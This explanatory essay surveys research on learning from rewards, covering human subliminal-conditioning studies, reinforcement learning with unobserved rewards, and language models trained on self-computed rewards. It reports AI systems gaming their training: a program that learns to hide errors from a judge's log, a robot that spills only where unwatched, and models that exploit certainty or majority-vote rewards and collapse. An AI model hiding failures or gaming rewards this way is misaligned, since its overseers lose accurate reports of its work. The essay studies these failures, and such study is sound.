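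The result has not held up well. In *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans*, Skora, Yeomans and colleagues (2021) used a more sensitive version of the task and concluded that people need to be aware of the cue. Members of the same group also failed to reproduce the effect in a registered replication, in which researchers commit to a method before collecting data (Skora, Livermore and colleagues, 2020, *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning*). In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of learning in people's heartbeat, which normally slows after a mistake. When people had not seen the cue, they found no difference in heartbeat between right and wrong choices.

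*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) reports a later experiment, the most informative of these. After every trial, people answered a question about a feature of the symbol and said whether they had any confidence in their answer, even a hunch. If the answer was correct and they had any confidence in it, the symbol was counted as seen and the trial was dropped. Learning was measured by d′, which is 0 when someone responds to winning and losing symbols alike. It was 2.90 with visible symbols and 0.03 with masked ones, although many of the masked symbols stayed on the screen far longer than in 2008. Pessiglione's result corresponds to a d′ of roughly 0.7. The new data are strong evidence against an effect of that size, but they don't exclude one below about 0.2.

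Skora and colleagues also found that people who had learned the symbols in plain view could not then respond correctly to them behind a mask. *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, by Höhmann, Jocham and Skora, reaches a similar conclusion about habits, which psychologists often assume run without awareness. Skora and colleagues infer that people need consciousness for any instrumental behaviour.

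But if people can't use a masked symbol even when they already know what it means, the mask may be keeping the symbol from every process that could use it, conscious or not. In that case the experiment provides little evidence about whether learning needs awareness, because the symbol never reached the learning process. The strict definition of "seen" makes this more likely, because Skora and colleagues dropped the trials on which most of the symbol got through.

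Some studies still report effects of cues that people can't see. In *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning*, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) found that people learned from masked cues, but only when they were attending to the place where the cue appeared. *Subliminal determinants of cue-guided choice* reports that a cue associated with reward pushed people towards similar rewards even when it lasted only 16 milliseconds. That experiment tested the cue's effect on choice, which doesn't require people to learn a new response to the cue. I think that people may learn a little from cues they can't see, under conditions nobody can yet specify, and that the 2008 experiment made the effect look larger and more reliable than it is.

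In all these experiments people could see the money, hear the "mmm-hmm" or hear the noise stop. Almost no one has tested whether people can learn from a reward they don't notice at all. The closest evidence concerns effort. In 2007 Pessiglione and colleagues flashed a picture of a pound or a penny before people squeezed a handgrip, and people squeezed harder for the pound even when the picture appeared too briefly for them to say which coin it was. But the coin appeared before the squeeze, so it was an incentive rather than a consequence. To test for learning, an experimenter would have to flash the coin after a response and see whether people repeat the response more often after a pound. If they didn't, the experimenter could use the handgrip to check whether the same brief pictures still changed how hard people squeezed. If the pictures did, the experimenter would know that the reward had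 reached the brain and that people had failed to learn from it. Without that check, a failure to learn would be as hard to interpret as the one with masked symbols.

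## Must an artificial learning system receive its reward?

When a person fails to learn from a reward, psychologists can rarely tell whether the reward reached the process that changes behaviour. With an artificial learning system, programmers can check by reading the code that calculates the reward and the code that uses it.

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, a learner interacts with an environment in steps. At each step the learner detects its situation and picks an action, and the environment sends back a new situation and a single number, the reward. The learner's task is to make the total reward as large as possible, usually with a discount on later rewards:

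total = r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …

If the discount factor g is 0.9 and the next three rewards are 0, 0 and 10, the total is 8.1. This definition doesn't require the learner to feel anything. But in their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the goal as maximising the total of a number that the learner *receives*. By that description, a reward that the learner doesn't receive would be a contradiction. Some researchers have since dropped the requirement that the learner receive its reward.

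### The rule and the policy

The learner has at least a policy, which chooses actions as the actor does in the actor-critic model, and a learning rule, which changes the policy. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) gives a typical definition of the policy as the probability of each action given what the learner currently observes. The reward is an input only to the learning rule, not to the policy.

One of the simplest learning rules, REINFORCE, changes the preference for the chosen action by

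learning rate × total reward × (1 − probability of the action)

Suppose a program goes left with probability 0.5 and gets a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its preference for left rises by 0.05 and its preference for right falls by the same amount, so it will go left about 52 per cent of the time. The policy has changed, but it holds no record of the reward. If the programmer then switches off the learning rule, the program will behave the same way even if the rewards double or stop.

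Some programmers give the reward to the network itself. In 2016 Jane Wang and colleagues trained a network whose inputs included its previous action and reward, alongside what it observed. After training, they froze the network's connections, so the learning rule no longer received rewards or adjusted anything. The network still shifted its choices towards whichever option was giving more reward, because its policy used the rewards it received as inputs. This may be the closest a program comes to noticing a reward, although we needn't suppose that it was aware of anything.

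### Is the reward also the goal?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a learning rule set to maximise reward doesn't necessarily produce a system that wants reward. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* calls a system a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, the task is to eat pizza, and a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza if it could have only one.

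When the system eats the pizza during training, it is rewarded, and the learning rule strengthens whatever processing led it to eat. That processing might respond to the pizza, to the smell of the oven, or to signs that a reward is coming, and the rule strengthens it in each case. If a policy can detect pizza but does not take the reward as an input, the reward may well train it to pursue pizza rather than reward.

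Some trained systems may still seek reward. If a system sometimes hits a switch in training that sends it the reward directly, the rule will strengthen that behaviour too. Turner argues that we can't infer a system's goal from the definition of its learning rule and have to find out what training strengthened.

Critics reply that some systems are built to plan. These systems learn to predict the reward that each course of action would bring, then choose the course with the highest prediction. Since every decision depends directly on predicted reward, it seems hard to deny that such a system aims at reward. In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods that adjust the policy directly, without a learned model of the world, such as REINFORCE. The critics are therefore right about planners, though a planner maximises its own estimate of the reward. If the programmer changes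 the real rewards after the planner has stopped learning, the planner will keep pursuing the old ones.

Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes the states a system tries to bring about from the measure used to improve it during training. A program whose training has ended only pursues target states, whereas people pursue them while continuing to learn. For example, a man may take the stairs to avoid the lift, while relief he isn't thinking about makes him more likely to take them again.

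### Who calculates the reward?

Sutton and Barto place the calculation of reward outside the learner, but not necessarily outside its body. A robot's battery gauge may be inside its chest, but it counts as part of the environment if the learner can't set the reading at will. Skinner also gave little importance to the skin as a boundary. If the learner could set its own reward, it could give itself a large one and do nothing else. Catania made the same objection to the example of a student who rewards herself with biscuits.

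Animals, however, do not receive a numerical reward from outside. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto argued that an animal's brain computes its rewards from sensations of the outside world and of its own body. When an animal tastes sugar, for example, its brain has to turn that sensation into a reward. The three researchers thought evolution had shaped how the brain does this. Animals never receive a score for how many offspring they have, but those whose internal rewards led them to learn useful behaviour left more offspring, so later generations inherited those rewards.

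One experiment used simulated animals that lived among boxes. The experimenters scored each animal by how often it ate, and searched a large set of possible reward functions for the one that produced the highest score. The learning rule received the rewards but not the score. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function rewarded the animal for opening boxes as well as for eating. Animals with this function opened the empty boxes, so they already knew how to open boxes when the food appeared.

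Harlow's monkeys, which took puzzles apart without any external reward, may have had a reward of this kind. Someone who could read the simulated animal's reward function would know why it opened boxes but not what the function was for, because its purpose came from the search that had selected it.

Programmers can design such a reward directly. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues gave a program a curiosity reward that was larger the worse it predicted the consequences of its actions. The program played *Super Mario Bros.* without any reward from the game and learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level. The programmers could measure its progress, but the learning rule never received that measurement. Curiosity could take the measurement's place because players who advance see new scenery, while players who die return to a beginning they have already seen.

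The substitute fails when surprises have nothing to do with progress. Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the learner a way to change channels at random. It became much slower at learning to reach the end of the maze. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* concerns a remedy, which is to reward learning progress instead:

reward = earlier prediction error − present prediction error

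This kind of curiosity would draw a monkey from a flickering screen to a toy train. If a learner's error in predicting the train falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while its error for the screen stays at 0.9, the reward, which is the drop in error, is 0.3 for the train and 0 for the screen.

Curiosity can lead a learner to look in the right places, but to learn which of the things it finds are good, the learner needs at least some information about the reward its programmer cares about.

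### A reward that nobody delivers

A household robot might learn from its owner's reactions, getting a negative reward when it spills water and a positive one when it washes the dishes. If it spills water while the owner is out, it receives no reward, positive or negative, although the owner would have disliked the spill just as much.

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, proposed a way to describe such cases. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next situation and the reward depend only on the present situation and action. They added a second process, the monitor, which stands between the environment and the learner:

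1. The environment produces a reward at every step, whether or not anyone sees it.
2. The monitor either passes the reward on or sends a mark that means "no reward observed". This mark is not a number, and in particular it is not zero.
3. The monitor has states of its own, such as whether the owner is at home, and the learner may be able to change them, for instance by pressing a button.
4. Monitoring can carry its own reward, usually a cost, which the learner always sees.
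5. The learner's aim is to maximise the sum of both rewards, including the ones it never saw.

In the last step, unlike in the textbook definition, a reward counts towards the learner's success even if its learning rule never receives it. The objective still makes sense because the programmer of a simulation can observe every reward and calculate how well the learner has done.

The older definition still has a problem if the robot's reward can come late, when the owner finds the wet floor. The water could dry first, or the robot could learn to spill only where the owner never looks. The robot would then never receive a negative reward, and by the older definition it would have done nothing wrong.

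### Paying to look

Suppose a learner chooses between two options 100 times. Option A gives a reward of 1, which the learner always sees. Option B gives a reward of 5, but the learner sees this reward only if it switches on a sensor, which subtracts 1 from its total. The net reward per choice is therefore 1 for A, 4 for B with the sensor on, and 5 for B with the sensor off.

A learner that treats an unseen payment as zero thinks that B is worthless with the sensor off. What it does next depends on whether it ever tries the sensor:

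| What the learner does | What it settles on | Total over 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Counts unseen payments as zero and never tries the sensor | A | 100 |
| Counts unseen payments as zero but discovers the sensor early | B, with the sensor always on | About 400 |
| Checks B five times, then trusts its estimate | B, with the sensor off | 495 |

In the last row, the learner earns 4 on each of the five checks and 5 on each of the other 95 choices, for a total of 495. A learner that knew everything from the start would earn 500, so gathering the information reduced the total by only 5. The learner with the sensor always on loses 1 on every choice, even when the sensor shows only what it has already seen.

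Counting unseen rewards as zero is worse when those rewards are negative. In an example from Parisi and colleagues, a learner can move back and forth between two places, losing 10 in one direction and gaining 2 in the other. It can ask to see its reward without penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as zero, it will ask before the gain but not before the loss. Each round trip then appears to earn 2, although it loses 8.

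Parisi and colleagues tested five ways of handling a missing reward on grids of nine squares. The learner gained 1 point for reaching the goal, and lost 10 for stepping on a penalty square and 0.2 for each monitored step. In one penalty grid, the learner could request monitoring directly. In another, it had to walk to a button to turn monitoring on or off.

| Treatment of a missing reward | Penalty grid, monitoring on request | Penalty grid with a button |
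|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | Walks through penalty squares unmonitored, then pays to see the reward at the goal | Presses the button but still walks through penalty squares |
| Skip the update | Asks for monitoring at every step | Moves at random when monitoring is off |
| Learn separate values for the task and for monitoring, and add them | Takes the best route | Gets stuck against a wall in one corner |
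| Learn separate values, and put the task first | Takes the best route | Never bothers to turn monitoring off |
| Fill in an estimate from rewards seen earlier | Takes the best route | Takes the best route |

The successful learner kept a table of the average reward it had seen for each action in each square. These averages did not depend on whether monitoring was on. If a robot with such a table is penalised for spilling water in front of its owner, it will predict the same penalty for a spill when the house is empty.

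Parisi and colleagues proved that this method eventually finds the best policy if the learner can get from any situation to any other, every reward is visible at least some of the time, and the monitor never reports a false number. The proof sets no limit on how long this takes. In their tests with noisy rewards, a learner that saw every reward was up to twice as fast as one that did not.

### Why hopeful learners don't look

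A learner must try an action and observe its reward before it can estimate that reward. A popular way to make learners explore is to start them with high estimates for every action. The learner then tries all the actions, and lowers its estimate for an action whenever the reward is smaller than expected. This works only if the learner can observe those smaller rewards.

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end, close to the start, and a large coin at the far right. The learner observes a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic learner starts with high estimates of both coins' values, so it takes the nearer one. It observes no reward, so its estimates stay high and it takes the same coin again. It never presses the button, because the penalty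 is known and its estimates of the coins are already high.

Their solution was to separate exploring from earning. The program counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, and picks the least-tried combination as a target. It goes there whenever

log(steps so far) / times tried

is above a threshold, and otherwise does what it currently thinks is best. With natural logarithms and a threshold of 1, a learner that has taken 1,000 steps will seek out anything it has tried fewer than seven times. After a million steps, it wants only 14 tries of each. The effort it spends on exploring therefore becomes a smaller and smaller share of the total.

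The program uses a second signal to learn how to reach the target. This signal is 1 when the program arrives and 0 otherwise, and the program can always calculate it, even when the monitor hides the external reward. This internal reward thus leads the program to places where it can observe the external one.

Parisi and colleagues compared this method with five others on several small grids, each with a range of monitors. One monitor hid non-zero rewards half of the time at random. To see its rewards under the others, the learner had to ask, press a button, find whichever expert was available, or perform a correct sequence of penalized actions. Hopeful exploration did best, as expected, when every reward was visible and nothing happened by chance, but it failed even with the random monitor. Only the new method usually found the best policy on every grid with every monitor.

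### The best policy when nobody can find out

All of this assumes that the learner eventually sees every reward. Suppose we add an option C whose payment no sensor can detect, and the learner knows only that it lies between −10 and 10. If C pays 10, a learner that sticks to B earns about 500 less over 100 choices than one that always chooses C. If C pays −10, choosing it is much worse than choosing B. The learner can't find out from experience which is true, because its experience would be the same in both cases.

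A best policy still exists, because C has a definite reward, but the learner cannot tell which policy it is. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, therefore looked for the policy that would be best if the hidden rewards were as low as the learner's observations allow. They call this policy minimax-optimal. In the example, it means treating C as worth −10 and choosing B.

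A learner that assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen would never explore, so the algorithm alternates between two kinds of episode. In one, it looks for rewards it hasn't yet seen and gradually gives up on those that never appear. In the other, it treats rewards it has still never seen as the worst possible and earns as much as it can. It may waste more steps when rewards are visible less often. If a sensor works only 5 per cent of the time, the learner needs about 20 attempts for each reward it sees.

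The algorithm beat the 2024 exploration method in 43 of 48 test environments and roughly matched it in the other five. When Kazemipour and colleagues specified in advance how a monitor with a 5 per cent sensor worked, the algorithm needed about 30 per cent fewer steps.

However, one of Kazemipour and colleagues' main demonstrations favours a pessimistic learner. It used a grid in which some squares had rewards that were never visible and were always −10, the lowest possible. The new algorithm learned to avoid these squares, while the older one kept visiting them. The same caution would have been a mistake if the squares had held high rewards. Kazemipour and colleagues acknowledge this with an example in which a learner avoids an unobservable treasure chest because it might be a snake. They also point out that the older method would eventually reach the same cautious policy if its estimates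 started low instead of at random, so the difference came partly from the starting values.

### A robot that waters cacti

People who have learned to water plants in the kitchen will water similar plants in the bedroom, rather than treat every unseen outcome as the worst possible. A table of averages can't generalize this way because it has no entry for the bedroom. In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the table with a neural network that predicts rewards from what the learner sees.

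Their simulated robot received a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, -1 for overwatering, and -0.2 for wetting the floor. It observed these rewards only in the left half of a room, but it learned to water the plants in the right half almost as well. Formally, nothing the robot observed could prove this behaviour correct, since the right half might have had quite different rewards. The network generalised from the plants on the left to those on the right, which worked because the same rewards applied to both.

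Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never saw. Although the cacti looked different from the plants, the robot watered them about as often.

To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward networks with different starting values. All were trained on the same rewards, so their predictions agreed for familiar plants and tended to differ for unfamiliar ones. They then repeatedly adjusted the robot's policy using ten networks drawn at random, counting only the five that predicted the least reward, or only the one that predicted the least. By this stage the robot had seen what happens to watered cacti, and the unmonitored half contained new kinds of plants. With the ordinary reward network, the robot watered one new kind about four times per episode. The cautious versions watered it about a fifth as often,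 and watered familiar plants slightly more. Whether this caution was justified depends on what the new plants were, which the robot could not find out.

### A judge who sees only part of it

For many tasks, programmers can't write a formula for the reward. Instead, they show a person two attempts at the task, ask which is better, and infer a reward from many such choices. The person's choices are then the only evidence of what the reward is.

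Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, start from the case where the judge sees everything. Let G₁ and G₂ be the total rewards that two attempts deserve by the judge's own standards. The usual assumption is that judges mostly pick the better attempt but sometimes slip, more often when the two are close:

chance of preferring the first = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(G₁ − G₂)))

The constant b measures how consistent the judge is. If b is 1 and the first attempt's total is 2 higher, the judge prefers it 88 per cent of the time. The formula also works in reverse, so if a judge with b = 1 prefers one attempt 88 per cent of the time, that attempt's total must be about 2 higher. With enough choices, we can recover all the totals, up to a single number added to every one. That number doesn't affect which behaviour is best, which is the same for totals of 3 and 5 as for totals of 103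 and 105.

Now suppose the judge sees only part of each attempt. In an example from Lang and colleagues, a program installs software and the judge reads a log. The program can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If an installation then fails, the judge can't distinguish it from one the program never attempted, and it looks better than one that visibly failed. A learning rule that treats the judge's choices as if the judge had seen everything will reward the program for hiding its errors.

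Training on a judge's ratings can also reward the opposite fault, which is reporting too much. If the judge suspects that a silent log means the program did nothing, the program may learn to print a long report that the judge would rather not read. Lang and colleagues proved a result for logs that are fully determined by what happened. When this training produces a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must, compared with a truly best policy that looks worse to the judge, make the judge overrate it more, sacrifice some real reward so that the judge underrates it less, or both.

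Working out what the judge believed does not always fix this. Suppose that a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was suppressing errors, and that the judge thinks the two equally likely. The judge's choices then depend only on the average of the two totals. Suppose this average is 3, relative to an outcome that the judge sees in full and that counts as 0. The totals with and without suppression could be 3 and 3, 6 and 0, or 0 and 6. A judge with any of these values would make the same choices, so more comparisons would not show which is right. If the learner settles on 6 for suppression and 0 otherwise, it will suppress errors even though it has modelled the judge's beliefs perfectly.

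A different log can sometimes separate the two. If the same two outcomes could also produce a second log, which the judge thinks three times as likely to mean suppression as not, and the judge values that log at 2, we have two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 3

0.25x + 0.75y = 2

The only solution is x = 5 for the open installation and y = 1 for the one with suppression. Whether the learner can identify the true totals therefore depends on what the judge sees and believes across all the attempts, and on how the total divides into rewards for separate steps. The learner also has to know the judge's beliefs, which differ from person to person and few people could state as probabilities.

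Lang and colleagues tried this correction on four simple installation problems with a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary training failed on all four, and the corrected training found the best behaviour on three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the judge's choices had not determined which behaviour was best. A more direct remedy is to let the judge inspect the machine itself after some of the installations. This takes more work than reading a log, but a few inspections could distinguish outcomes that no number of logs could, much as five readings of the sensor settled the value of option B.

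## Can a language model learn from rewards it computes itself?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. To train the model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, programmers usually use an answer key instead of a human judge. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the key. The learning rule receives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

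Many learning rules then subtract the average reward for that problem from each solution's reward. If the model writes eight solutions and two are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The rule makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all eight solutions get the same reward, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that problem.

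Answer keys are expensive to produce, and nobody has one for unsolved problems. In 2025, several groups tried replacing the key with a number that a program can always calculate from the model's own output.

### Reward by majority vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, rewarded a model for agreeing with itself. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers:

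1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution.
3. The program treats the most frequent answer as correct.
4. The learning rule receives 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for each that gives the most frequent answer and 0 for the rest.
5. The learning rule changes the model, and the changed model produces the next vote.

Suppose the model writes only eight solutions, of which five say 12 and three say 15. The five earn 1, the three earn 0, and the average is 0.625. An answer key would give the same scores if 12 were right and very different ones if 15 were:

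| | Score from the vote | Score from a key that says 12 | Score from a key that says 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each solution that says 12 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| Each solution that says 15 | −0.625 | −0.625 | +0.625 |

The vote rewards the five solutions whether or not 12 is right, because the truth plays no part in the calculation.

It worked surprisingly well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialised mathematics model, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which isn't a mathematics model, rose from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions, and a smaller version gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems but only 17 on the hardest.

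After training, a single solution from Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right more often than the original model's vote over 64 solutions, even though the model had only the vote to learn from.

Part of Zuo and colleagues' explanation is that a wrong vote still produces many correct rewards. On AIME, the vote at first picked the right answer to only 37 per cent of the questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose the right answer is 9 and eight solutions say 12, 12, 3, 7, 15, 20, 31 and 40. The vote picks 12, but the other six solutions still correctly get 0. The 92 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because the only solutions that training makes more probable in this example are the two that say 12. If one of the other six had said 9, training would have made it less probable too.

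### Reward for certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used the model's certainty as the reward, much as Guggenmos and colleagues proposed that people use confidence when they get no feedback. Their measure, self-certainty, is larger the further the model's probabilities for the next token are from being all equal:

certainty at one token = −(1/V) × [log(V·p₁) + log(V·p₂) + … + log(V·p_V)]

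V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p₁ to p_V are their probabilities. The reward for a solution is the average certainty over all its tokens. In a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a certainty of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The certainty is the same whichever token has the 0.97, so a model can score as highly for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer.

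Unlike a vote, this reward doesn't need final answers that a program can compare, so programmers could also use it for essays or computer code. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems with seven solutions to each, making the more certain solutions more probable. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model:

| Reward during training | MATH-500 | School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
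|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 |
| Answer key | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 |
| Majority vote | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 |
| Own certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 |

Certainty did slightly worse than the key on mathematics and much better on programming, which none of these models had practised during the training.

Some of the gains may have little to do with reasoning. An even smaller model went from 9 to 53 per cent on MATH-500, but before training it answered chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that the early improvement under certainty rewards came mainly from following instructions better, and that reasoning improved only a little.

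Zhao and colleagues also found that their method failed when they measured certainty with a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training learned to raise its reward by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, and its accuracy collapsed after about 100 updates. In their experiments, measuring certainty with the current model prevented this.

### Why training on wrong votes can help

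Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation of how a model can become more accurate than the majority votes it learns from. All problems share the same model, and the learning rule adds up the changes from a whole batch of problems before applying them. In their measurements, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answered it. In one batch of 256 problems, the majority vote was wrong on 76. They estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82 per cent of those 76.

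A language model can learn from rewards it computes itself if the mistakes largely cancel out. A hundred errors of equal size that push the model in unrelated directions add up to only about ten times one error (the square root of 100), rather than the hundred times they would reach if they all pushed in the same direction. The useful changes share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh unrelated mistakes.

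To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the rewards from an answer key and compared the resulting update with the correct one. A score of 1 means that the two updates point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and a negative number that they conflict. (The scores are estimates, so they can come out slightly above 1.)

| Reward | Agreement with the correct update |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.00 |
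| Key with 20% of rewards flipped at random | 1.01 |
| Key with 20% flipped according to the solution's length | 0.29 |
| Key with 31% flipped according to the solution's length | −0.13 |
| Own certainty | 0.90 |
| Own certainty, corrected for length | 0.97 |

The same number of wrong rewards was harmless in one case and ruinous in the other. Wrong majority votes had the same kind of effect as the random flips, because the model's mistakes on different problems had little in common. They would do more damage if the model had a general misconception. For example, if it counted both ends of every interval when it should count only one, many of its votes would be wrong in the same way, and training would reinforce the mistake.

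The model also improved on problems outside the training set. Its majority answer had been wrong on 66 hard test problems, and after 20 updates it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as expected from simply voting again. Training with the answer key still worked better. On MATH-500, 20 updates raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7 per cent to 77.2 per cent with votes and to 84.5 per cent with the key. Wilson and colleagues could not explain this gap by the errors in individual updates.

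Collecting more votes prevents only some wrong majorities. Suppose a model says 15, the right answer, on 60 per cent of its attempts and 12 on the rest. With eight attempts, 12 will win a majority about 17 per cent of the time, and with 64 attempts only about 4 per cent of the time. If the model instead says 12 on 60 per cent of its attempts, more attempts make 12 more likely to win. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that errors of this second kind are generally impossible to identify without outside supervision. Their method addresses the first kind by updating the model more cautiously when the vote is unreliable. It matched or beat the best existing method in 24 of 30 tests.

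### Agreement without accuracy

Wilson and colleagues followed training for only 20 updates. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied longer training and found a limit. Suppose a model gives its most frequent answer with probability p. If the learning rule took full advantage of the majority reward, with a penalty for moving away from the current model, the new probability would be

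p·e^(1/b) / (p·e^(1/b) + 1 − p)

where b is the strength of the penalty. If b is 1 and the model says 12 with probability 0.625, the probability rises to 0.82, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real updates are smaller than this, but He and colleagues proved that they lead to the same place, as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more probable. The model ends up certain of whatever it already preferred.

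The proof considers one problem at a time, so it leaves out how training on one problem affects others, which Wilson and colleagues measured. A study by He and colleagues also found this effect. They trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using a certainty reward. The model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems, and on the rest it became surer of the answer it already gave. But training on a problem that the model kept getting wrong could lead it to solve a different one.

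In training on about 17,000 problems, all five self-computed rewards tested first raised the model's accuracy and then lowered it. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 updates. How the model failed depended on how the reward was calculated. One reward was the probability of the whole solution, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token solution has a probability of 0.35 and a hundred-token solution 0.00003, so the model learned to write very little. Rewards that averaged certainty over the tokens avoided this, but two of them taught the model to repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

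In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same large set of problems. For 400 to 600 updates, the model improved about as fast as one trained with the answer key. Then its reward jumped and its accuracy on other tests collapsed. It had begun to write essentially random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. This earned a high reward because majority voting rewards a model for agreeing with itself, and a model that answers "1" to everything always does.

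After the collapse partway through training, the self-computed reward could still change the model's behaviour, but it no longer tracked what the designers wanted. The designers could read the reward exactly, and the learning rule received it on every update, so it was observable in both senses. But the reward measured only agreement, so someone had to check the model's answers against the correct ones to discover that the model had stopped solving problems.

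How long self-computed rewards track accuracy depends on the amount of training data. In He and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse within 600 updates, while one trained on 512 or more did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this is because a model trained on a small set soon gives the same answer to a question every time. All its solutions then earn the same reward, so their scores are 0 and learning stops before it can do much harm. A large set keeps supplying questions that the model answers inconsistently, and the model can easily earn reward on all of them by giving every question the same answer. This makes self-computed rewards more promising for adapting a model to a small set of questions than for training it indefinitely.

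Results also depend on the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was the only one tested that stayed stable under prolonged training, and only with majority-vote rewards. With certainty rewards, it collapsed after about 200 updates. Zhang and colleagues found that certainty rewards usually helped base models, which have learned only to continue text, for about 20 updates. Performance then declined, sometimes below its starting level. Models that had already been trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse. As training went on, the models also used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a solution changes course. Certainty rewards discourage these words because the model is typically unsure of the next token there.

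The damage can spread to other subjects. According to *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that collapsed on mathematics under certainty rewards also got worse at programming and general knowledge. Models that collapsed under majority voting stayed about as good at both, perhaps because they had learned to fake the final answer and left most of their reasoning intact.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they kept the answers to 1 per cent of the problems and checked the model on those to decide when to stop training. This works well but again requires some known answers. Second, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. Third, they collected all the votes from the original model before training and never updated them. A model can't match these fixed votes by giving one answer to everything, because the votes differ from problem to problem.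 The frozen scorer in Zhao and colleagues' experiment offered no such protection, because it would score anything the model wrote. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes, though nearly as accurate as fresh ones, produced much less of the useful change.

Another remedy is to get evidence from outside the model. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains votes because each round rewards it, and how checking solutions with a tool can overturn it. In the example with eight solutions, a calculator that confirmed one of the three 15s would provide stronger evidence than another fifty votes.

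### Better scores from random rewards

The reward may not be what makes a model improve, although all of this assumes that it is. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that models such as Qwen2.5-Math could become substantially more accurate even when the rewards were random or wrong, according to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) follows them in defining three such rewards. One gives each solution 1 or 0 with equal chance, another gives 1 to wrong solutions and 0 to right ones, and the third gives 1 for matching a majority answer that is known to be wrong.

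A reward decided by coin toss is the same on average for right and wrong solutions, so it contains no information about mathematics. Wilson and colleagues found that the update from a random reward was unrelated to the correct update. The improvement must therefore come from the model or from some other part of the training procedure.

Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* points to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems in the text it learned from. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* similarly argues that the training activates memorised shortcuts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change the model. It argues that with clipping, random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is, and it considers its training data free of contamination. These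 explanations are compatible, since a model whose output becomes less varied may rely more often on something it has memorised or already does well.

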